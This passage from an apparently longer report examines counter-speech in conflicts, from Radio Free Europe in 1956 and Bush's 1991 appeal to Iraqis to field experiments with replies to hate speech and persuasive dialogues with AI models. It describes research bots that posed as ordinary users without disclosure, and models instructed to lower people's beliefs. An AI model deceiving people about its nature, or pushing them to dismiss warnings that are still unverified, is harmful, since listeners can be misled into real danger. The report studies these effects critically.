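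Accurate news probably explains more of it. On 29 October RFE's correspondents described a huge rally in New York and a crowd of five thousand in Cleveland calling for help for the Hungarian people. Other reports covered food from Dublin and blood from the Finnish Red Cross. These reports were true, but public sympathy didn't mean that the American army would intervene. Johnson, who worked for RFE, concludes that if the broadcasts misled people about Western support, the problem lay mainly in the good programmes. RFE/RL (2016), the station's successor, also accepts that listeners inferred Western intervention from the tone of some commentaries and from the existence of the broadcasts.

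### What the reviewers asked

In December 1956 RFE's policy adviser, William Griffith, graded 308 programmes, giving 171 an A or a B, 81 a C and 56 a D or an F. He complained of too much rhetoric and emotion but found few real violations of policy, and he didn't count the attacks on Nagy among them. At the CIA, Meyer (1956) told the director in *Review of Radio Free Europe Hungarian Broadcasts* that the station had neither incited revolution nor promised military intervention.

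Both organisations were reviewing their own work. But the German Foreign Office borrowed the tapes, and it reportedly cleared the station of promising military help too. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told the press in January 1957 that the station had not promised armed support, though some remarks could be misinterpreted. The opposition Social Democrats objected that the review ignored the attacks on Nagy.

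The reviewers were probably right that, apart from Thury's hint, the station made no promise in its scripts, but the scripts can't show what people fighting on the barricades thought they had heard.

Historians still disagree about how much harm the broadcasts did. By Johnson's account, Charles Gati argues that RFE egged on the most radical rebels and should have backed Nagy, who might have won limited reform that Moscow could tolerate. Johanna Granville thinks the broadcasts probably helped bring on the Soviet crackdown. Johnson replies that RFE hardly figures in the Soviet records of that decision, and that by late October power had passed to people in the streets, whom Nagy could not control. Mink (2024) writes in *Radio Free Europe in 1956, as Hungarian Refugees Remembered* that nobody has ever proven the older charge that the West started the revolution, and that the uprising shocked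 the West, although Hungarians are debating the question again.

Johnson makes the stronger case about Soviet motives. It's harder to rule out that false hope kept some people fighting Soviet tanks after they should have run. One veteran told him that the fighters were too busy in the streets to listen to the radio, but that can't have been true of everyone. RFE dismissed thirteen of its Hungarian staff, including Thury.

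### Iraq, 1991

On 15 February 1991, while an American-led coalition was bombing Iraq to force its army out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush visited a factory that made Patriot missiles. According to the transcript at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library (1991), he said the bloodshed could also stop if the Iraqi army and people were to "take matters into their own hands" and force Saddam Hussein to step aside. He did not promise them anything. Voice of America broadcast the remark to Iraq.

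Iraqis could also hear a clandestine station that had gone on air on 1 January. Shortwave Archive's *Voice of Free Iraq* reports that Syria, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states lent it frequencies, and that it had a studio in Jeddah. Its announcers said they were speaking from Baghdad. That was almost certainly false, and it implied that the announcers shared their listeners' danger.

*Sources* (1991), an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, reported that Bush had signed secret orders in January authorising the CIA to aid Iraqi rebels, and that NBC had said the CIA was funding the station. A broadcast on 24 February told Iraqis to rise up and overthrow Saddam, according to Surf Wiki, a weak source that reproduces a Wikipedia article.

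Iraqis rose up on 1 March, starting with soldiers returning from Kuwait. Joost Hiltermann of the International Crisis Group, who was there, says in WFIT's *President George H.W. Bush And The Aftermath Of The Gulf War* (2018) that the revolt spread to 14 of Iraq's 18 governorates.

Human Rights Watch's *Endless Torment* (1992) describes how little help the Iraqi rebels got. On 5 March 1991 a Pentagon general said that American forces would not let weapons reach them. At the edge of the southern city of Samawa, American soldiers watched Iraqi artillery fire on a hospital and houses. The ceasefire barred Iraq from flying planes but not helicopters, and Iraqi helicopters fired on rebels and fleeing civilians. Bush said Iraq shouldn't use helicopters in combat, but his officials never settled whether to shoot them down, and American forces did not do so.

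Human Rights Watch estimates that government forces killed tens of thousands of civilians. Nearly two million people fled. The rebels also executed hundreds of prisoners, perhaps thousands. A young Kurdish refugee told the organisation, "You broke Saddam's leg, and told us to break his head. And then?"

At a press conference on 16 April, which the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library also holds, Bush agreed that he had suggested the revolt but denied implying that American forces would support it. Taken alone, his words of 15 February support that denial. But listeners heard them from the commander of forces that were already destroying Saddam's army. Washington also seems to have had a different audience in mind. Peters (1991), in *US leaving Iraq to civil war*, reported the official line that Washington had wanted Saddam's military to rebel and would not assist groups such as the Kurds.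 But Bush had addressed "the Iraqi people" as well as the military.

Nobody can say how many people would have stayed home without the speech. Human Rights Watch describes the revolt as largely spontaneous, rooted in years of repression, two wars and a sense that the regime was suddenly weak.

### How a listener gets the odds wrong

Suppose a man in Basra will join a revolt only if he thinks it has at least a 40% chance of success. He puts its chances at 10% without American help and 70% with it. At first he thinks there is a 20% chance that help will come, so his estimate is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 10%, or 22%, and he stays at home. Then he hears the American president call on people like him to act. He raises the chance of help to 60%, which raises his estimate to 46%, and he joins. If the US government never meant to send help, the revolt's real chance of success was still 10%.

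These numbers are invented, but they show how a speaker can fatally mislead listeners without saying anything false. The speaker also has little reason to check what listeners are inferring, because he gets what he wanted if the revolt succeeds and is not among those who die if it fails.

The calculation leaves out a point in the speaker's favour, which is that revolts get stronger as more people join. A call that reaches everyone may therefore raise the real chance of success as well as the chance people imagine. In Iraq that effect was too small to matter. Human Rights Watch thought that once loyalist troops had regrouped, only massive foreign help could have saved the rebels.

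In April Bush asked Iraqis to take another risk, and this time he sent troops to protect them. Hundreds of thousands of Kurds were freezing in the mountains on the Turkish border, and he wanted them to come down to camps in northern Iraq. He said his government would not tell them "you will be protected" and then fail to protect them. He also kept Iraqi aircraft out of the north. A year later about three million people, mostly Kurds, lived in a rebel-held zone there, and most of those who had fled abroad had come back. The Shia in the south had no such protection, and far fewer of their refugees wanted to return.

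### Is it safer to ask for restraint?

Most counter-speech in a conflict asks people to hold back, which sounds much safer than asking them to revolt. Such appeals worked, or at least did no visible harm, in Poland. After riots in Poznań in June 1956, Jan Nowak, the head of Radio Free Europe's Polish service, asked listeners to stay calm and "refrain from acts of despair". In November he told them that the United States was too far away to protect Poland from a Soviet attack. But Poland's communists still controlled the country, and Moscow had accepted their new leader. A broadcaster on the Hungarian side later said that his colleagues couldn't ask people to be moderate while the Soviet army was in Budapest.

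In southern Iraq, "stay at home" would have been terrible advice, but leaving could also be fatal. Fewer people fled there than in the north, partly because the flat country offered no cover, and soldiers went through neighbourhoods executing young men by the hundred. A resident of Najaf told Human Rights Watch that on 17 March loudspeakers ordered people to leave the city for their own safety and head north. He said thousands of people, mostly women and children, gathered on the outskirts, and helicopters opened fire. He estimated that 250 to 300 people were killed. Other refugees also described the attack, though Human Rights Watch could not confirm the number.

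In April the Iraqi government offered an amnesty. The UN's special rapporteur on Iraq noted repeated allegations that the authorities punished or executed Kurds in Irbil's stadium after they returned home under the offer. If the allegations are true, a well-meaning charity that passed on the offer would have put the people it persuaded in the same danger.

Calls for restraint mix two requests that should be kept separate: to give up an attack and to give up self-protection. "Don't cross the river" asks the young men in the schoolteacher's village not to raid the herders' camp. They can obey it and still post guards. If the herders are coming, the village loses whatever it might have gained by striking first, but it still has people on watch. "Nobody is coming, go to bed" asks the village to give up its guards as well.

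The second message becomes more dangerous when a machine sends it often. If one such rumour in twenty is true, a system that answers all of them with "go to bed" will be right 95% of the time, but it will leave all twenty villages with nobody on watch, including the one about to be attacked.

### The cost of saying nothing

A deployer doesn't make people safe simply by withholding every risky message. Hungarians were already fighting in October 1956, and if Radio Free Europe had gone silent, they would have been left with Radio Madrid, which told them about volunteers who didn't exist. Johnson rightly argues that a broadcaster can't leave out important news just because listeners may misread it.

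His argument that RFE couldn't have announced that no army was coming, because only Western leaders could speak for their governments, is less convincing. He himself quotes Maurice Latey of the BBC, who told listeners in English and Hungarian that the West could not intervene because that would mean a world war. Latey also said that those "on the sidelines" could not encourage anyone to shed blood. RFE's own policy memo had contained much the same message about intervention since March. The discouraging message was therefore available, and people deciding whether to go on fighting needed it more than any other.

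Iraqis also needed to know that no help was coming. Officials in Washington were ruling out intervention from 5 March, but Hiltermann says people inside Iraq understood this only when Saddam turned his tanks and helicopters on them. An earlier, blunter broadcast might have given some of them time to get away.

So the objection to silence is good when people already face a danger and lack a fact that would help them choose, but much weaker when the message would draw them into a danger they could have avoided. Without the call to "rise up", Iraqis would still have been living under Saddam, whose campaign against the Kurds in the late 1980s had made tens of thousands disappear. But they knew that danger better than anyone in Washington, and could decide for themselves when to risk their lives against it.

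### Before the message goes out

Anyone planning to send such messages, with or without AI, can ask what action they are requesting, who will suffer if the message is wrong, and what promise readers may infer from it. The answers differ even among four short texts the schoolteacher might send on the night of the river rumour.

| Message | What it asks for | Who suffers if it is wrong | What readers may hear as a promise |
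|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't cross the river tonight." | Giving up a raid | The village, if a raid would have stopped a real attack | Very little |
| "Nobody is coming. Go to bed." | Giving up the guards | The whole village | That somebody has checked |
| "The police know. Wait for them." | Putting off self-defence or flight | Those who wait | That the police will come in time |
| "Come to the school. It's safe here." | A journey in the dark | Families on the road and in the school | That somebody will guard the building |

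The last column also depends on the sender. "The police know" is just information when a schoolteacher says it, but it sounds like a commitment when it comes from a UN mission with armoured vehicles ten kilometres away, even if the mission didn't intend one. Organisations with the power to protect people therefore have to be the most explicit about when they won't use it.

One way to find an implied promise is to add the sentence "We can't protect you if this goes wrong" and see whether the message still persuades. "Don't cross the river tonight" would be almost as persuasive with it. In Bush's appeal of 15 February, the equivalent sentence would have told Iraqis that American troops would stay where they were. If fewer people would have risen up after hearing that, the appeal worked partly by implying that American troops would help, a promise Bush says he never made.

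## Do public replies to hate speech work, and does AI make them better or worse?

A reply to a hateful post usually puts its readers in much less danger than a call to revolt does, and its effects are far easier to test. Researchers find hateful posts on a site, reply to a random selection of them, and compare what the users who got replies do next with what the other users do. Most of these experiments took place on Twitter, now X. Replies that people wrote in advance have often reduced hateful posting a little. People sometimes rate a language model's replies as more persuasive, but in the main test on real users those replies did no better than stock messages, and in some respects did worse.

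### Who delivers the rebuke, and what it says

In an experiment published in 2017, Kevin Munger used bots to rebuke Twitter users who had used slurs against black people, varying the bots' apparent race and number of followers. *Counterspeech*, Buerger's 2024 review of the research, reports that white men were most likely to change their behaviour when the rebuke came from an apparently white account with many followers. Accounts that appeared black, or that appeared white but had few followers, influenced them less. A new AI account has no followers or group identity unless its operators invent them.

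Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, varied the message instead. They studied 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages, sending each an appeal to empathy, a joke, a warning about consequences or nothing. Only the appeal to empathy had a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. According to Buerger, users who received it were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet than those who received nothing. They also sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks.

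But they also sent 91.6 fewer tweets overall, so some of the fall in hate may come from people using Twitter less, perhaps because a stranger had annoyed them. The people they used to attack might not care about the reason, but getting someone to tweet less is different from persuading them.

### Sectarian hatred in Arabic

The study closest to an armed conflict is *#No2Sectarianism* (Siegel and Badaan, 2020), which covered 957 Twitter users who had posted slurs against Shia Muslims. Slurs of this kind became common as the Syrian civil war escalated. An account in the name of Mohammed Ahmed criticised most of these users and left the rest alone as a control group. Some messages appealed to a shared Arab identity and others to a shared Muslim identity, with or without an endorsement from elite figures. One message made no appeal to identity.

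Only the religious appeal with an endorsement worked in the full sample. Its recipients sent, on average, about one fewer anti-Shia tweet than the control group in the first day and 6.4 fewer over the month after the reply, the longest period measured. The median user had sent only three such tweets in the month before the experiment, so much of the month-long difference must come from a minority of very prolific users.

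Most of the users lived in the Gulf states. Among those in Yemen, Syria and Iraq, no message had a significant effect. Siegel and Badaan suggest that criticism on Twitter isn't enough to stop people from expressing hatred where sectarian violence is part of daily life, though they add that the sample may have been too small to tell. The small sample seems at least as good an explanation. There were only 183 of these users, or about 30 for each message, and the endorsed religious appeal was also associated with about six fewer tweets among them. In groups that small, the difference could be real or due to chance.

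Siegel and Badaan also ran a survey experiment with 500 people in Lebanon. The endorsed religious message made people rate sectarian tweets more harshly and tweets against sectarianism more favourably. It didn't clearly make them less willing to share the sectarian ones.

A language model could have written any of these messages, but the endorsement has to come from a real person whom the audience respects and who agrees to be named.

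### Messages against armed groups

In 2020 Sarah Carthy and colleagues systematically reviewed experiments on counter-narratives for the Campbell Collaboration. They found that counter-narratives had some effect on risk factors such as hostility towards other groups, but no clear effect on people's intention to act violently.

Average results may hide harm to the people it is most important to persuade. In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?*, Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues (2020) asked 886 American Muslims to read either a neutral text about political systems or a short message against ISIS (also called Islamic State). The message described the group's cruelty, called such groups power-hungry liars or quoted the Quran, and the researchers attributed it to the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector. Support for ISIS fell very slightly on average but rose among people the researchers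 considered at greater risk of radicalisation. They conclude that policymakers should avoid counter-narratives.

The study's evidence is too weak to support that advice. It measured people's risk by how strongly they agreed with two statements, one about enjoying a clear and structured way of life and the other about disliking unpredictable situations. Many people with no extremist leanings would agree with both. The answers about ISIS are also hard to believe. Average support was 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though one of the questions was whether respondents would consider joining and half the sample had finished a postgraduate degree. This suggests that some members of the online panel clicked through the survey without reading it.

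An experiment by Facebook staff found almost the reverse. Saltman, Kooti and Vockery (2021), summarised by Buerger, showed pop-up messages to users who had engaged with content sympathetic to Islamist terrorist movements. The messages made no noticeable difference to most users, but some of those who had engaged most with violent extremist material later sought out less of it. This study deserves more weight because it tracked what people did, although its researchers worked for the company they were studying.

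*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in Nigeria that tried to reach people before they posted. The researchers identified 73,136 X users who had engaged at least twice with hate against Nigerian ethnic groups. For 20 weeks they targeted a random half of them with adverts containing a 42-second video of Nigerian celebrities promoting better behaviour. X delivered the adverts to fewer than half of the intended users, and those it reached saw them about 50 times each on average.

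Hateful posts fell by 2.5% in the half the researchers targeted, and by an estimated 5.5% among those who received the adverts. About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. As with Hangartner's empathy messages, people also posted less overall, by 4.6%. Users whose earlier posts had been more hateful than average did not change significantly. One reply from a stranger probably won't do much to change them either, since seeing a celebrity 50 times had no clear effect.

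### Llama 3 against stock messages

Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, ran the main field experiment on replies from a modern language model. In June and July 2024 they searched X for posts using a list of ethnic slurs and ordinary words such as "Muslim", "Nazi" and "parasite". They checked each post by hand because the ordinary words also appear in posts that aren't hateful. They randomly divided the 2,664 users in the final analysis into five groups.

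One group got no reply. Two groups got stock messages that either asked for empathy ("Imagine those words aimed at you or someone you love") or warned that hate speech could damage the user's reputation. For the other two groups, Meta's Llama 3 model wrote replies of two or three short sentences tailored to each post, again with either empathy or a warning. When someone called the investor Bill Ackman a parasite, the model replied that such labels can perpetuate stereotypes and might have legal repercussions.

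The replies came from accounts that posed as ordinary users. They had unisex English names, posted about sunsets and reposted NASA. People ran the accounts and checked the tone of every reply before it went out. Recipients learned of the experiment only afterwards, which is itself an ethical problem.

The researchers followed each user for two weeks. They used software to count hateful posts and to score how toxic (abusive) each user's posts were compared with before.

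| Reply | Users who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Stock empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| AI empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Stock warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

Most of the differences in the table could easily be luck. After adjusting for users' earlier behaviour, Bär and colleagues found four that were statistically significant:

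- Users who got a stock warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than users who got no reply (p = 0.022), a reduction of about a ninth.
- Users who got AI empathy were 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete their post than users who got no reply (p = 0.035).
- AI warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than stock warnings (p = 0.032).
- AI empathy led to more toxic posts than stock empathy, by 2.80 percentage points (p = 0.048).

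The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the replies had no effect. The researchers compared each type of reply with silence, and AI messages with stock messages, on all three outcomes, for a total of 18 comparisons. They should therefore have expected about one statistically significant result even if no reply had any effect. They found four, but none remains significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons.

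The numbers are also small. If the groups were equal in size, about 38 users deleted their post without any prompting, and about 20 did so after an empathetic AI reply. That difference is worrying, but the evidence supports nothing stronger than the title's "may backfire". It better supports the more modest conclusion that replies from Llama 3 showed no significant advantage over ten stock messages, five for each approach.

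### Was the AI to blame?

The experiment can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of tailoring, because a model wrote all the tailored replies and people wrote all the stock messages. If people had written tailored replies to the same posts, those replies might have done just as badly.

The result for stock empathy is also evidence against attributing the drop in deletions to AI. These human-written replies lowered the chance that people deleted their posts by 2.62 percentage points (p = 0.055), almost as much as AI empathy did, and the two did not differ significantly on this measure.

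Yet very similar messages had worked on the same site a few years earlier. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) report an experiment from the winter of 2021–22 with 2,102 users, probably in the United States, who had posted xenophobic tweets. The replies, stock messages written by people, asked users to imagine how a member of the targeted group would feel, asked them to recall the last time someone attacked them online, or told them about a friend whom such tweets had hurt.

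Among users who got one of these messages, 8.7% deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% of those who got no reply (p = 0.003). The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A fourth message, which only expressed disapproval, had no significant effect. Xenophobic tweets also made up a smaller share of later posts by users who got the empathetic replies, but that difference could be due to chance.

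Empathetic replies were followed by more deletions in 2021–22 but fewer in 2024. Bär and colleagues suggest that the platform had changed. Elon Musk bought Twitter between the two experiments, and they cite reports that it had become more hostile and that hateful users faced fewer consequences. This may explain why empathy stopped working. It is a weaker explanation for why stock warnings, which had no significant effect in Hangartner's experiment, were the only replies that reduced hateful posting in 2024. Warnings should have had less effect if users had less to fear.

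Users may also have recognised the AI's writing, and people often react badly when they realise that a machine is offering them empathy. That is plausible, but Bär and colleagues did not ask users who or what they thought had replied. The published samples are easy to dislike whoever wrote them, because they tend to repeat the insult, explain why it is harmful and end with a lecture about respect.

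Bär and colleagues also tried GPT-4, then among the strongest models available, and saw no qualitative difference between its replies and Llama 3's. Current models write much better than Llama 3 and might sound less preachy, but that may not help much if people mainly dislike being corrected by a stranger.

Automation alone doesn't seem to make replies backfire. In the Reddit experiment from the first section, Bilewicz and colleagues (2021) had a disguised bot answer 454 personal attacks with disapproval, an appeal to norms or an appeal to empathy. Buerger reports that all three reduced the share of personal attacks in users' comments over the following 60 days. But the control users came from other forums on the site, so differences between forums may explain some of the effect.

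### What onlookers and targets take from a reply

Most replies fail to win over the person they address. Of the 418 answers that Gennaro and colleagues' accounts received, 13 were apologies and 180 repeated the hatred or attacked the account. A reply can still do some good among onlookers, even if its target is furious.

In the same experiment, xenophobic tweets that got no reply averaged about two likes, and those that got an empathetic reply averaged about 0.9. The difference is no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the gap may also come from counting deleted tweets as having no likes, but the replies caused too few extra deletions to explain most of it, unless the deleted tweets were unusually popular.

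Other studies have found similar effects on the audience. In Slovakia, Miškolci, Kováčová and Rigová (2018) replied to Facebook comments that disparaged Roma. According to Buerger, the people who wrote those comments did not change, but more comments in favour of Roma appeared in the same threads. In Nigeria, Jahani and colleagues found that accounts received fewer hateful reposts when more of their audience had been assigned the celebrity adverts. Weaker evidence (p = 0.075) suggested the same for reposts by people outside the experiment. This suggests a way to limit the reach of committed haters without persuading them.

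The tone of a reply seems to matter more than its sophistication. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analysed more than 130,000 German Twitter discussions, beginning at the peak of the migrant crisis in 2015. Replies that simply stated an opinion without insulting anyone, even if they gave no facts, were followed by the least hate. The replies weren't randomly assigned, so this result may partly reflect calmer conversations. But if the finding holds, ordinary users can write the most useful kind of reply without AI.

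Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2020) were asking people in Germany to comment in online forums when two terrorist attacks occurred. After the attacks, participants wrote more hateful comments about refugees than before in forums that still contained hostile comments, but not in forums where the researchers had removed the hostile comments. So what other people appear to tolerate may matter most just after an attack. But this experiment tested removing speech, not replying to it. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers with 180 people, replies had no significant effect on what participants wrote.

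In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how a chatbot's replies to hate speech affect onlookers. They showed hateful posts with replies from a bot called Civilbot to people who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet online. Participants mostly found the bot credible and took its replies as a sign of what a community accepts, but they thought its reasoning was shallow. Arguments and facts generally worked better than denunciation or expressions of solidarity, especially when the tone was friendly.

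Some felt encouraged by the bot to speak up, while others felt that it had already answered for them. When it argued badly, some lost interest and some wanted to step in and do better. The risk that people will stay silent is a serious drawback in a village chat group, because if the schoolteacher's neighbours leave the reply to a bot, the young men never learn that their neighbours oppose the raid.

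A public reply may not undo the hurt that hate speech causes its targets. Obermaier, Schmuck and Saleem (2021) showed Islamophobic statements to 362 Muslims in Germany. According to Buerger, the statements threatened participants' religious identity whether or not someone had replied, and even if the person replying was also Muslim. But participants who saw a reply were less inclined to respond with hate themselves. Reducing hateful responses could be the most valuable effect of counter-speech in a conflict between two armed communities.

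### Replies that people rate highly

The title of Cima, Miaschi and colleagues' *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) appears to contradict the experiment on X. They had Llama 2, an older model, answer toxic comments from political forums on Reddit, and tried 36 ways of setting it up. In some versions the model also received earlier messages from the thread, ten of the user's previous posts or a summary of the user's style and interests. Online participants then rated a selection of the replies.

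Giving the model the conversation and the user's history, without further training it, made its replies seem more suitable and persuasive. Several other kinds of tailoring made the replies worse than generic ones.

Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the word "generic". To Cima and colleagues, a generic reply is one that a model writes after seeing only the toxic comment. Bär and colleagues gave Llama 3 exactly that much information and called the result contextualised. The two studies therefore compare different things. It could be true both that replying to a single post is no better than using a stock message, and that knowing more about the person would help. (It would also mean collecting the posts of people in a war zone, which has its own dangers.)

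The other difference is that Cima and colleagues measured ratings. Raters who call a reply persuasive are usually judging whether it would persuade someone else, and they have no pride at stake because they didn't write the comment it answers. Even people who sincerely say they will behave better often don't. Bär's study contains a small example of this gap. In a survey of 500 people, AI-written warnings were as easy to recognise as warnings as human-written ones were, but on X the AI warnings were followed by more hateful posts.

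| Study | Who wrote the messages | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | People | Behaviour: deletions and later tweets |
| Siegel and Badaan | People | Behaviour on Twitter; ratings in Lebanon |
| Gennaro and colleagues | People | Behaviour: deletions, later tweets, others' likes |
| Jahani and colleagues | People | Behaviour: hateful posts and reposts |
| Bär and colleagues | People and Llama 3 | Behaviour: deletions, later posts, toxicity |
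| Bélanger and colleagues | People | Survey answers about support for ISIS |
| Cima and colleagues | Llama 2 | Ratings of replies |
| Wang and colleagues | A chatbot | Ratings, stated intentions and interviews |

The favourable results for AI are all ratings or stated intentions. Only one study in the table tested whether AI replies change behaviour, which is too little evidence to conclude that they can't. But a charity choosing a tool for a conflict should not treat high ratings as a substitute for that test.

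### From fewer posts to fewer attacks

None of these studies measured violence offline. Jahani and colleagues cite research linking online hate to attacks on refugees in Germany and ethnic persecution in Myanmar, so reducing online hate might also reduce violence. But someone who deletes a post out of embarrassment or fear of the police could still join a raid.

The experiments also tested replies to a different kind of speech from the kind that matters in many wars. Most found their subjects by searching for slurs, names of targeted groups or posts that software had classified as hateful. The river rumour contains no slur, and the people who receive it need to know whether it is true more than they need an appeal to empathy. Evidence that a reply gets Americans to delete insults is therefore little evidence about whether a correction would stop a preemptive attack.

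Gennaro and colleagues replied within 24 hours and then watched for effects over four weeks, but in the schoolteacher's district the attack would be over by morning. Her message would also go to a closed group of people who know her, whereas almost every reply in these experiments came from a stranger. Being known to the group probably helps her, judging by Munger's findings and those of Siegel and Badaan on trusted messengers, but nobody has measured how much.

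A direct test would randomly assign villages to a reply service and count attacks, much as the radio researchers counted deaths and surrenders. But attacks are rare. Suppose one village in 50 suffers an attack in a given year. With 100 villages in each group, researchers would expect two attacks in the group without the service and, if the service halved attacks, one in the group with it. They couldn't distinguish that difference from chance. They would need thousands of villages, many years or a more common outcome that reliably comes before violence, such as men gathering with weapons.

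## Can a private conversation with an AI change minds across a conflict?

In the experiments on private dialogue, people agree to spend several minutes discussing something they believe with an AI model, which responds to the reasons they give. A reply on X, by contrast, is an unsolicited sentence or two from a stranger. The private conversations often change what people say they believe, but nearly all the participants are paid volunteers in the United States or Britain. The few studies of people in or near a conflict mostly used AI to ask questions or draft shared statements, while people made the arguments.

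Most of the dialogue experiments follow the same steps. Participants describe a view and rate how strongly they hold it, often from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign each person to either a model instructed to argue against that view or a control conversation about something harmless. Everyone rates the view again immediately afterwards, and in many studies again some weeks later. The effect is the difference between the groups, so anything that shifts both equally, such as second thoughts after writing the view down, cancels out.

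Thomas Costello and colleagues made the method well known in 2024, when private conversations with an AI lowered belief in classic conspiracy theories, such as those about the Kennedy assassination, by 12 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

### Arguing with antisemitic conspiracy theories

Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tried the method on beliefs much closer to those that contribute to ethnic violence in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In January 2025 they recruited 1,224 American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, supported the work, according to Ynetnews' *Brief chat with AI significantly reduces belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*.

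One group argued with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had instructions to debunk the theory. A second group chatted with the model about working from home. The third group only read a notice that called their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory but gave no arguments against it.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the group that discussed working from home, and by 9.3 points more than in the group that read the notice. The notice made clear what the researchers wanted to hear, so if participants had lowered their ratings just to please them, it should have worked nearly as well as the conversation. The debunking worked for all six theories, though less well for the quarter of participants with the strongest overall belief in them.

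On average, the debunking conversation did not significantly change how favourably participants rated Jews. Most hadn't rated them unfavourably to begin with. Among the 266 who had, ratings rose 7.3 points more after the debunking than after the control chat.

Five to six weeks later, 896 people came back. Average belief in the debunking group, which had fallen from 82 before the conversation to 67 just after it, had risen to 70. Belief in the control group had drifted down, as often happens when researchers select people for their extreme answers, so the gap between the groups had narrowed by more than the debunking group's rise. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the immediate change remained, both in belief and in the attitudes of the 266.

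That estimate comes from checking whether the people who had shifted most at first were still the furthest from where they started, not from comparing the randomly assigned groups. When those groups were compared, the effect on belief was still significant but the effect on attitudes to Jews was not. So there is good evidence that the conversations weakened a false belief for over a month, but only weak evidence that they reduced prejudice for that long.

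### Days after a shooting

Conspiracy theories about Jews are centuries old, and a model's training data contains many refutations of them, whereas the river rumour is an hour old. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on conspiracy theories whose age falls between these. The first, with 472 people, took place within 11 days of the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024. The second, with 1,042 people, took place about a week after the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025.

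Both times, the conversation lowered belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points compared with an irrelevant chat. That is roughly half the effect in the antisemitism study. The conversation also reduced that belief more than a plain list of the known facts did.

Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model used less evidence than in debates about older theories and more often urged caution, asked open questions and recommended reliable sources. Some of this would suit a rumour in a village, since telling people that the facts aren't known yet, and who might know them, is good advice whether or not the rumour is true.

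But the model was told to lower belief, so it had to argue against claims that nobody had finished investigating. Wrongly dropping a suspicion about a shooting does an American very little harm, but a farmer in the Tana Delta who wrongly dismisses a warning may be asleep when the attackers come.

The Kirk experiment also measured support for political violence, and the conversation had no effect on it. Support was already near the bottom of the scale in every group, so it had little room to fall. No AI dialogue experiment seems to have measured support for violence among people living through a war, so this null result is about the closest evidence available.

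### Opinions about somebody else's war

*Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) studied opinions about a war, but among people far from it. In December 2024, 811 Americans rated their position on a seven-point scale from ending all support for Ukraine to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win. They then spent up to six minutes talking with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which was instructed to move them to the midpoint, "keep the current level of support", using fact-checked arguments chosen for the side they had started on. Polarisation fell by about 20 percentage points relative to a control group.

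That figure probably overstates the chatbot's effect. The control group also discussed Ukraine with a model, which was instructed to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion. Some of the 20 points may therefore come from the control chatbot hardening people's views.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration, had a more informative comparison. Some participants talked to the chatbot, some talked to a person who would earn a dollar for persuading them, and some only read the list of arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders had. All three moved people towards the middle by about 10 points, with no significant difference between them. If a leaflet listing the arguments would also work as well as a chatbot in a war zone, a charity there should use leaflets.

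The midpoint also deserves some suspicion, because a policy isn't more correct for lying between two others. Keeping military aid at its current level affects Ukrainians who took no part in the chat. Hruschka and Appel, in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, accept that moderation is the wrong goal when one side's position is, for example, racist. Their experiments with 1,035 Americans covered issues such as gun regulation and aid to Ukraine. A chatbot that argued firmly made people's views less extreme. One that argued but also acknowledged their views and asked questions did the same, and also made them feel warmer towards people who disagreed with them.

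Feelings can also change when opinions don't, much as Rwandan listeners changed their norms but not their beliefs. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had chatbots play Democrats or Republicans in conversations with 1,983 Americans. People felt warmer towards the other party after talking with a chatbot from that party that agreed with them on an issue, but their own positions didn't change.

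In the district by the river, a simulated herder could similarly tell the young men that he wants peace too, but the real herders might not want it. A villager who relaxes his guard because of an invented herder is therefore taking a risk, unlike an American who likes Republicans a little more because of an invented one.

### Why these models persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

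A conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. This conflicts with Walter's result on immigration, perhaps because Walter gave every persuader the same arguments, while these models could raise new ones whenever someone objected.

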